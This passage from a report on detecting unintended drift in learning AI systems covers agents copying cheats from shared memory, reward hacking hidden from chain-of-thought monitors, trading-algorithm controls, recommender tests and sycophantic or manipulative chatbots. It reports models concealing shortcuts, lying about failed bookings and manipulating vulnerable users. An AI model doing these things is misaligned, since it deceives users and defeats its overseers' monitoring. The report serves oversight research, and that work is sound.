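| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

All five rates returned to within three points of their starting values, so the content of the experience caused nearly all of the increase.

Vaid's handover experiment applies the same idea to a conversation. When the same agent continued to a second problem, seeing a cheat accepted raised its cheating rate from 32% to 70%. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate rose from 32% to 39%. With 168 agents in each group, the standard error of this 7-point difference is about 5 points, so it could be chance. Most of the effect therefore came from something in the conversation that was missing from the notes.

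The handover doesn't show which part of the conversation carried the habit. The conversation contained the teammate's cheat, and usually also the agent's own cheat and its reasoning about it. An operator could separate their effects by keeping the teammate's cheat in the conversation and replacing the agent's own submission with an honest one. On a live team, starting a fresh agent may remove most of a habit, provided the handover notes don't contain it.

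Finding the responsible entry in a large memory takes more work. If only one entry is responsible, the operator can remove half the entries, see whether the behaviour persists, and keep halving. This would search 1,000 entries in about ten rounds. It fails when several entries contain the same lesson, because either half may be enough to produce the behaviour. Dabas and colleagues found that even a small fraction of biased memories could cause nearly the maximum drift. Replaying the tests with older snapshots of the memory may then be quicker, since it shows when the behaviour began and which entries were new.

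The test also depends on what the agent retrieves. Many agents load only a few stored entries for each task, so a harmful entry has no effect on a test task if the agent doesn't load it. The operator should choose tasks close to the ones that raised suspicion and record which entries the agent loads.

Deleting an entry from memory may not remove its lesson, because the agent may already have copied that lesson into a summary or a workflow rule. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing such copies, or on how agents behave once they start learning again. An operator should therefore repeat the test after the cleaned agent has been working for a while. It is also unclear whether deletion is enough in teams of agents, as Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared record stops it from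 spreading.

### Written reasoning as evidence

When a strategy comes from something in the context, that source often appears in the model's written reasoning. Agents that cheated in Vaid's experiments gave reasons such as "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". An operator who read that would know to try removing the team records first.

A model's stated reasoning can suggest why it acted as it did, but this needs checking because the model can leave out what influenced it. Vaid puts more weight on the experiments that changed only the label on a cheat. Sound reasoning also doesn't guarantee sound behaviour. In the trading simulation, several models identified the correct goal but failed to pursue it effectively.

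Besides examining the written reasoning, Vaid used an activation probe on a small Llama model to measure signs that the model had been told cheating was allowed. The scale ran from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for one with explicit permission. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The two confidence intervals overlap, so the effect of the label is uncertain, but both scores are clearly above zero. What an agent reads in a shared record can therefore show up in its activations as well as in its written reasoning.

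Penalising a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut can teach it to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 0.4 on average, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 0.8. A shortcut that the model mentions then earns 0.2, which is less than honest work, but one that it doesn't mention still earns 1.

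To estimate how training affects written reasoning, Google analyzed a small earlier run that was not used for any production model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Over the course of training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

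If hacks rose in line with those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. An operator who counted only hacking-related words would have reported a large improvement.

A model's reasoning may become uninformative even if it is left out of the reward. Vaid cites work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which models learned to conceal reward hacking even though training penalised only their final actions, and the concealment carried over to new tasks.

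More capable models may also reveal less in their reasoning even without such a penalty. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their steps and are better at keeping particular content out of their reasoning when told to. Some are also more likely than earlier models to get past monitors that see only their actions. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than expected.

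A model that can leave something out of its reasoning on request may not do so unprompted. Still, a lack of suspicious reasoning is now weaker evidence that the model is behaving as intended, and the strength of that evidence can change with each new version. An operator can check this by comparing how often the model mentions shortcuts in its reasoning with how often its actions show it taking them. If the mentions become less frequent and the shortcuts don't, the reasoning has become a less reliable way to detect them.

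## Change approval in algorithmic trading

A detector is useful only if someone has a duty to act on its warnings and a way to stop the system. Since January 2018, European law has required firms that trade by algorithm to meet both conditions, and to approve and record changes to their algorithms. The rules are written as if an algorithm changes only when a person changes it, but one that learns can also change on its own.

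### The European rules, from first test to annual review

The main law is MiFID II, the EU's directive on financial markets. Its detailed rules for trading firms are in RTS 6, a technical standard formally titled *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which also applies in Britain.

RTS 6 begins by requiring a firm to set out who approves the development, release and updating of its algorithms, and to keep its trading desks separate from its risk and compliance staff so that nobody can hide unauthorised trading. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm responsible for every order and the trader, desk or client behind it. In practice, the firm needs an inventory of algorithms with a named owner for each. It remains fully responsible for any algorithm it buys.

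Before releasing an algorithm, the firm tests it in an environment separate from live trading. The firm has to make sure the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets, and that it still works when markets are under stress. It also checks that the algorithm communicates properly with each exchange. Someone designated by senior management must then authorise the release. A "substantial update" goes through the same process. For each material change to the software, the firm records what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

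The firm also sets limits in advance on the number of instruments and exchanges, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions. During trading, automatic controls block orders that are too large or too far from a set price. An execution throttle switches the system off after a strategy has run a set number of times, and a designated employee must switch it back on. The trader in charge and an independent risk team both monitor trading in real time, and their alerts must arrive within five seconds of an event. A separate surveillance system looks for market manipulation and produces its alerts by the next trading day. In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately ("kill functionality" in RTS 6).

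Once a year, the firm reviews its algorithms, strategies and controls, and senior management approves the resulting report. The review includes stress tests at twice the highest volume of messages and trades in the previous six months.

### When a change counts as material

Much of this depends on what counts as a material change, and firms have interpreted the term differently. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, tried to clarify it in a non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing defines a material change as one that could affect how an algorithm, system or strategy behaves, how risky it is or whether it complies with the rules. Its examples include switching to a new data feed, entering a new market and retraining a machine-learning component.

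This definition is broad, since almost any retraining may alter behaviour. Read literally, it would require a firm that updated its model as often as Cursor updates Composer to test and approve about five versions a day. The briefing leaves some room for judgement, because it requires testing after every material change but says only that good practice is to "consider" retesting after the listed examples.

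ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. To catch this, a firm has to compare each version with the last approved one, but the briefing doesn't specify how to measure the accumulated change.

ESMA defines an algorithmic trading strategy as a set of decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective", such as market making, and results in observable trading behaviour. It wanted a common definition because firms could otherwise treat trading in many markets as one strategy or claim to have thousands. The definition works well for rules that people write but is harder to apply to a learning algorithm, whose trading can change while its code and objective stay the same. The firm would then have to examine the trading itself to discover that the strategy was new.

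ESMA notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. It advises supervisors to check how firms take AI into account in their annual reviews, and expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. Firms should also consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals, including those from reinforcement learning, when they set order limits. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is open to annual review.

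The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined how ten firms that trade with their own money apply RTS 6. It found that most had a clear and consistent definition of a material change, but some had not clearly documented one. Some also had out-of-date policies or unclear procedures for testing and release. The review gives no exact numbers, so it is hard to know how common these problems were. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required attestations, or formal assurances, from two firms.

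Some firms went further than the rules require, either by having a senior manager approve every change, material or not, or by looking for changes that staff had wrongly classed as non-material. The second practice comes closest to a search for quiet changes, but it still starts from a list of changes that people made. Many firms also recorded each algorithm's intended behaviour in the inventory, so a reviewer can compare it with the algorithm's actual behaviour.

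The FCA found two weaknesses that matter for learning systems. Some firms considered the risk of market abuse more in surveillance after trading than in testing before release. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some had a poor understanding of how the algorithms were developed. Such a firm is much like a customer whose AI provider updates a model without changing its name, except that the firm is legally responsible for the result.

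### American rules and the failure of Knight Capital

The main American rule, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), focuses on brokers' access to markets. Brokers must have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits, and each broker's chief executive must certify those controls every year. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, issued guidance in 2015 on developing, testing and supervising trading algorithms.

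Banks have separate guidance on the models they use. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the best-known version, SR 11-7 of 2011. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes a regulator's statement that the guidance sets no enforceable standards. RiskTemplate's *SR 11-7 Just Got Replaced After 15 Years* (2026) explains that the guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI, and CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that regulators plan to ask for information on them separately.

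The SEC's first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), was against Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once activated a function named Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody tested whether the function still worked.

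A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed. On 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million and later paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

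From 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the failure. A retest in 2005 or a procedure for acting on the emails could also have prevented it. An automatic limit, unlike these measures, doesn't depend on anyone finding the mistake. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew at an even pace to their final total of $6.65 billion, they passed $2 million in about a second. An alert after five seconds, the maximum delay under RTS 6, would have come when they had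 reached about $12 million.

Knight also lacked a procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its staff tried to find the problem while the router was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Incoming orders still had the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. Operators who plan to fall back on a reference version should therefore test it with current inputs and settings, because it may not work if the rest of the system has changed.

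### Trading algorithms that learn to hold back

Change approval can catch failures that start with an installation, as Knight's did. But a learning algorithm may adopt a new strategy without an installation, and then the firm cannot name anyone who made the change.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market where this could happen. In each period, two trading algorithms receive an asset's true value and decide how much to buy or sell. Other investors ignore the news, buying when the price is below the asset's usual value and selling when it is above. Noise traders place random orders, and a market maker sets the price. The two algorithms cannot communicate, and each tries to maximise its own profit using Q-learning, as in the pricing experiments described earlier. Their inputs are the previous price and the asset's previous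 and current values. With 3,100 combinations of these inputs and 15 possible order sizes, each algorithm's table has 46,500 entries.

Large orders move the price towards the asset's true value, which reduces the profit on every unit. Suppose the asset is worth d more than its usual price, and each unit ordered raises the price by λ. If the algorithms order x₁ and x₂ units, the first one earns

x₁ × [d − λ(x₁ + x₂)]

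With d and λ both set to 1, the formula gives these results when the two algorithms trade alike:

| | Order size | Profit for each algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own profit for the period | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| Three quarters of the way to cartel profits | 0.292 | 0.122 |
| Cartel that maximises joint profit | 0.250 | 0.125 |

The middle row corresponds to what the algorithms learned in a market with little noise and many investors who ignore news. Averaged over 1,000 sessions, their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, which is about 75% of the way to the cartel level. In the simplified calculation, each order is only an eighth smaller than under competition.

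When noise is low, the algorithms sustain these profits by trading cautiously as long as the last price movement was moderate. After a large movement, both algorithms trade aggressively for about two periods and then return to caution. The researchers tested this by adding unexpected orders to the market. An order worth 0.25% of an algorithm's usual order had no effect on average, while orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similarly aggressive trading. Algorithms that couldn't see the last price earned no extra profit. That result is better evidence of a punishment strategy than the forced price cuts in the pricing experiments, because it shows that the profits depend on the information needed to punish.

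When noise is high, prices reveal too little about the other algorithm's trading for this to work. Profits stay high because of a bias in learning, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". In an invented example, an aggressive order pays either 110 or −90 with equal probability, so it is worth 10 on average, and a cautious order always pays 8. The algorithm starts with correct estimates and moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. If the first aggressive order loses 90, its estimate falls from 10 to 0. The algorithm then switches to cautious orders and, apart from rare random experiments, places no more aggressive orders that could correct the estimate. If the first one earns 110, the estimate rises to 20, and the algorithm keeps placing aggressive orders until losses bring the estimate down. Overestimates are therefore corrected, but underestimates tend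 to persist, so both algorithms end up trading too cautiously, which raises profits for both.

Each algorithm earned about 54 per period in both the low-noise and high-noise markets, but the strategies were quite different. When the researchers forced one algorithm to trade more aggressively, both traded aggressively in the next period in the low-noise market, but the other algorithm didn't react in the high-noise market. A test for retaliation alone would therefore miss the strategy used in the high-noise market.

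It is debatable whether either kind is collusion. *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects that colluding means having a secret agreement, and that the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results, as profits above the competitive level when either trader could gain briefly by trading harder at the other's expense. They accept that the learning bias might not count as collusion under the definition in the earlier pricing study. The objection matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but it matters less to an operator who wants to know whether an algorithm has started trading differently.

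A stronger reason for doubt is that the simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, and each period is the entire life of an asset. At one period a minute, 20 million would take 38 years. But Dou and colleagues point out that firms often train such algorithms in simulated markets before release. The algorithm would then have learned to hold back before approval. The firm could catch the behaviour at that point, but it might instead approve that version as the reference, and later drift measurements would show nothing wrong.

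### Which control would notice

Suppose a firm approves a competitive algorithm and lets it keep learning in live trading, and its orders gradually become an eighth smaller. The code, objective and settings haven't changed, so the change record is blank. Order limits won't catch this, because smaller orders are further from the limits. Real-time monitoring is designed to detect disorderly trading, which the smaller orders may not cause. Profits also rise by about a tenth, which is unlikely to prompt an investigation.

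Manipulation surveillance has a slightly better chance. In the low-noise case, it might flag occasional bursts of aggressive trading, although each would look like a reaction to a price movement. The firm's system also covers only trading that passes through the firm. Detecting that two competitors are both holding back would require data from both, which an exchange or regulator is more likely to have.

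The annual review is the existing control most likely to find the change, if reviewers give the current and reference versions the same signals and compare their order sizes. They can repeat this as often as they need, so a difference of an eighth should be easy to measure. RTS 6 requires a review of each strategy but doesn't prescribe this comparison, and a year is a long time to wait for it. A firm could make the comparison every day, or use a CUSUM to track live order size relative to the trading signal. Either method would show that the algorithm had become more cautious, but the firm would still need experiments like those of Dou and colleagues to find out why.

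### Applying the rules to other learning systems

An operator can easily adopt the inventory and named owners for an AI agent, but the inventory has to cover the agent's memory, system prompt and tools as well as the model. To trace an unrequested refund the way a trading firm traces an order, the operator has to record which version of each was in use when the agent issued it.

Hard limits transfer well because they work whatever caused the behavior. The customer-service agent that learned to offer unrequested refunds could have a daily limit on their total value, beyond which a named employee has to approve each one. ESMA says traders must not be able to override such a limit or get around it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones, so firms have to check the total as well as each part. Checking the total would also stop an agent from replacing one large refund with several small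 ones.

Most trading limits are maximums, however, and a system can quietly change its strategy by doing less. Algorithms that hold back place smaller orders, and Composer made fewer edits when it learned to ask questions instead. Operators therefore need minimums too, such as an editing rate below which someone has to investigate. A minimum works better as an alert than as an automatic block, since there may be good reasons to do less on a given day.

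Agents, like trading algorithms, need a way to be stopped, and Knight's experience is a good reason to practise using it. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorder in the market, and to test their continuity plans every year. The equivalent test for an agent would cover unfinished tasks. It should also include restoring an approved copy of the agent's memory, because restarting the same model with the same notes could bring the behaviour back.

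Change events work less well as the trigger for approval. ESMA's definition covers retraining, so it could apply to a model that gets new weights every five hours, though applying it that often would be impractical. It is harder to apply to an agent that writes a note to itself after an ordinary conversation. Requiring approval for every note would defeat the purpose of the memory, but exempting notes would have let the refund strategy through. For such a system, measured drift from the reference version also has to trigger approval, perhaps only when it exceeds a pre-agreed range.

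## Launch tests and holdbacks in recommender systems

Under the trading rules, the approval process starts when somebody changes an algorithm. Companies that run recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or songs each user sees, rely more on experiments with live users. An experiment can measure how a new version affects users even if nobody understands why, so it could in principle detect a strategy that nobody intended.

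### From offline evaluation to holdback

After changing a ranking algorithm, engineers usually start with *offline evaluation*. They run the new version on logged data to see, for example, how well it predicts past clicks. This is easy, but the log doesn't show how users would have reacted to items the old algorithm never showed them. The next step is a randomised test, or *A/B test*, in which the company assigns a small share of users at random to the new version, keeps a comparison group on the old one, and compares the averages. Both groups use the service on the same days, so a holiday or a big news story affects them equally.

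*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities know about launch tests. Large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 of these tests a year, and a typical test lasts between three days and three months.

With so many tests, a company needs a standard rule for deciding what to launch. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the one behind Spotify's recommendations to its teams. It uses four kinds of metric:

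- *Success metrics*, such as minutes of music played. At least one has to improve significantly.
- *Guardrail metrics*, such as minutes of podcasts played. For each, the test has to show that any loss is smaller than a margin chosen in advance.
- *Deterioration metrics*, such as the share of users whose app crashes. None may get significantly worse. All success and guardrail metrics count here too.
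- *Quality metrics*, which check the experiment itself, for instance whether the two groups have the intended sizes.

Guardrails can block good changes. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing all five. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore give each test more statistical power, which takes more users or more time.

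In the launch review that follows, people also weigh benefits and drawbacks that the metrics leave out. Some companies are automating part of this review. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that run recommender experiments and return a verdict of keep, extend or discard. Severe deterioration blocks the change, and a moderate problem sends it to a human reviewer. Companies usually release an approved change to a growing share of users, so they can stop early if something breaks.

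Finally, the company may keep a *holdback*, a group of users who stay on the old version, to measure the new version's long-run effects. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies typically measure launch metrics for one to two weeks and holdback metrics for 6 to 12 months. Some holdbacks last much longer. Twitter began keeping one group of users on a chronological feed in 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that this group had about 38% fewer impressions (views of posts) per day.

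A holdback can also reveal losses too small for any single launch test to detect. Suppose a company launches 50 changes in a year, and each reduces a guardrail metric by 0.2%, which is within the permitted margin and too small to count as a significant decline. Every change passes, but the metric ends the year 9.5% lower (0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.905). Comparing users who received all 50 changes with a group that received none would reveal the whole loss.

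### When the first weeks mislead

Facebook once removed several quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. The most important terms covered clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues report that, after a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than users whose ranking still included the terms. A one-month launch test would therefore have supported removing the terms.

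YouTube saw the reverse when it ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group.

The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted mostly consider such reversals rare. At Netflix, a review of 200 tests found that launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of cases. This is reassuring about ordinary changes, but two months may be too short to reveal a reversal like Facebook's. The evidence is also selective, because teams usually end tests with very large effects early and reserve long holdbacks for their most important changes. The experts named content quality as one of the areas where reversals are more common. That is worrying for an operator trying to detect a quiet change, because a recommender that learns to favour clickbait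 would change the quality of the content it shows.

*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models mathematically how a short test can mislead when a new algorithm changes which kinds of user stay. In the model, the test can show better recommendations and the user base can grow at first, even though the change permanently harms the service. The test measures only the first period, so it doesn't capture how the harm compounds in later ones.

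### Two versions that learn from each other's users

A recommender usually keeps learning during its own launch test, and both versions often learn from the same pool of data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. Let Y(version, data) be how much people use the service. The company wants to know

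Y(new, data from the new version) − Y(old, data from the old version)

but the test measures

Y(new, mixed data) − Y(old, mixed data)

Suppose a new version shows more unfamiliar videos, which lowers its engagement by 2 points, but what it learns about them raises engagement for both versions. That gain would be 10 points if all users were on the new version, and it is 5 points when half are.

| | Old version | New version |
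|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the new version | 100 | – |
| Half the users have it (the test) | 105 | 103 |
| Everybody has it | – | 108 |

In the test, the new version looks 2 points worse. Launching it would in fact raise engagement by 8 points, from 100 to 108.

Brennan and colleagues found signs of this bias in a large live test that assigned whole countries to either the old version or a new one that promoted recently published content. Among countries on the old version, engagement with that content was higher where users' tastes were similar to those of users in the new version's countries, apparently because the old version had learned from the other group's data. The company could train each version only on its own users' data, but a recommender with less data performs worse, and one version may lose more than the other. Assigning clusters of similar users to the same version reduces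 the bias without discarding data.

### A recommender that changes after the test

A recommender can also change because of something that was never meant to affect it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a short-video platform's campaign to get people to sleep. For one week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. Late-night use among the randomly chosen users who got the boost rose by 14.75%, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. Higher use persisted for several weeks after the boost ended.

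Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been underestimating how much some users liked celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them any, it had little data to correct the estimate. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender updated itself and kept showing related videos afterwards. The platform's logs support this explanation, since the mix of videos in users' feeds also changed. New viewing habits may account for some of the lasting effect. Whatever the cause, a team that stopped measuring when the campaign ended would have missed the effect.

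Holdbacks are hard to use with such a system. If the holdback group's recommender keeps learning from everyone's data, it may pick up the new strategy too, and the comparison will show no difference. If the company freezes that recommender instead, it becomes outdated as new videos and tastes appear, and the two groups will increasingly differ even without a new strategy. Sigerson and colleagues list comparisons between evolving systems as an open problem. A company could run both kinds of holdback and compare them, though this would keep more users on an older service.

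### Making users easier to please

A recommender can get more clicks by learning what people like or by making its users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that a system causes in its own inputs. A news recommender could do this by driving away readers with unusual tastes or by altering the tastes of those who stay. If a launch test measures only clicks, an increase could come from either a better service or more predictable users.

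Systems that optimise only the immediate result often leave this opportunity unused. Krueger and colleagues tested whether a different training method could make a system exploit it, even with the same reward. In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
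| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The designers want the agent to consider only the current round, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it has learned to improve its own future inputs, as a recommender would by reshaping its users' tastes.

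Agents with ordinary training almost always defected. *Population-based training* trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. When this was added with large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Q-learning agents trained without this selection also cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, so selection wasn't the only cause.

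In a simulated news service, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests more and shifted the mix of readers sooner. The extra change appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, so a company that tested a weak recommender might wrongly conclude that a stronger one was safe. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but poorly in the news service.

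Because the researchers designed the simulation so that articles would change readers, it provides no evidence of how much real readers change. The result about selection may still matter for launch tests. A company that tries many versions and keeps those with the best results after two weeks is also selecting among learners. A version that has made its test group easier to please by then is more likely to be kept.

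### Estimating the shift before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting such changes before release. They train a model on past recommendations and choices to infer each user's preferences and how these develop. They then simulate the same users with the new recommender and compare the predicted preferences with a "safe" alternative. One safe alternative is the user's initial preferences, and another is the preferences the user would develop if recommendations were random. The distance is

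D = Σₜ (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ)

where xₜ describes the item the user chose at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences at that point, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the safe alternative. If a user values their chosen videos at 8 but would have valued them at 2 under the safe preferences, that step adds 6.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table shows how much users valued what they chose, judged by three sets of preferences:

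| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises long-run engagement, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender would win a launch test based on engagement. Its users like what it recommends, but judged by their earlier preferences, those recommendations have slightly negative value.

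In practice, a company would have to estimate users' preferences. In a separate run with recommenders trained on the learned model, the estimates still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but they put the unpenalised recommender's total score at 7.17 when its true score was 3.36. The method therefore seems better suited to comparing two versions than to deciding whether one passes a fixed threshold. It also depends on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, which is harder to justify for real people. Random recommendations are also a debatable baseline, since a real user might stop using a service that offered them.

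### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI uses similar steps to approve updates to ChatGPT. In April 2025, it approved a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably increased the shift toward sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

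OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company decided to launch the model based on the good results, despite the testers' vague unease.

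The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had just become part of the reward, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that learns to earn thumbs-ups should do well in a test that counts them, whether it has become more helpful or more flattering. A guardrail metric is more informative if nothing in training rewards it.

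OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and a slower rollout would probably have exposed fewer of them before anyone recognised the problem.

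OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. The company also decided to:

- add sycophancy tests to the launch process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch;
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

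These rules would probably have stopped the April update, because testers had noticed something. They are less useful when nobody notices anything, as when GPT-5.1 later reached users with its calculator hacking and a growing tendency to mention goblins.

### Manipulating only the users who respond to it

GPT-4o's flattery was widespread enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days. A model that manipulated only a few people would be much harder to catch. Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in simulation how training on users' ratings could produce such a model (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, November 2024).

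"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" describes experiments in which a small Llama model repeatedly talked to simulated users and was trained on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When every user gave feedback that the model could exploit, it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. As a therapy chatbot, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. As a booking assistant whose booking tool had failed, it often told users the booking had succeeded. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

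In a more realistic test of the therapy chatbot, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while other users seemed independent. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and appropriate advice to everyone else, even when the descriptions didn't say that the 2% were gullible.

This model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to training improved such scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. The booking assistant then stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of their trips instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. As with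 Composer's discarded tool calls, filtering the data left the model another way to avoid a bad rating.

A launch test that compares averages would probably miss the therapy chatbot's behaviour because, as explained earlier, averages can hide changes confined to 2% of users. The test data might still reveal it, since this kind of manipulation raises ratings mostly among the people it affects. If nearly all of a new version's gain comes from a small group, the company has good reason to read that group's conversations. Williams and colleagues found that a language model could recognise the therapy chatbot's overt encouragement but could miss subtler steering. Usually only the developer can run this check, because it requires conversations like those in training.

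The study's main weakness is that all its users were simulated. The GPT-4o update has since provided evidence from real users that rewarding thumbs-ups can contribute to sycophancy. That evidence doesn't show whether a deployed model would learn to single people out, because OpenAI's account describes a general shift. Composer also learns from real users' reactions, but its two known habits exploited gaps in the reward rather than weaknesses in people.

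### What outsiders can detect

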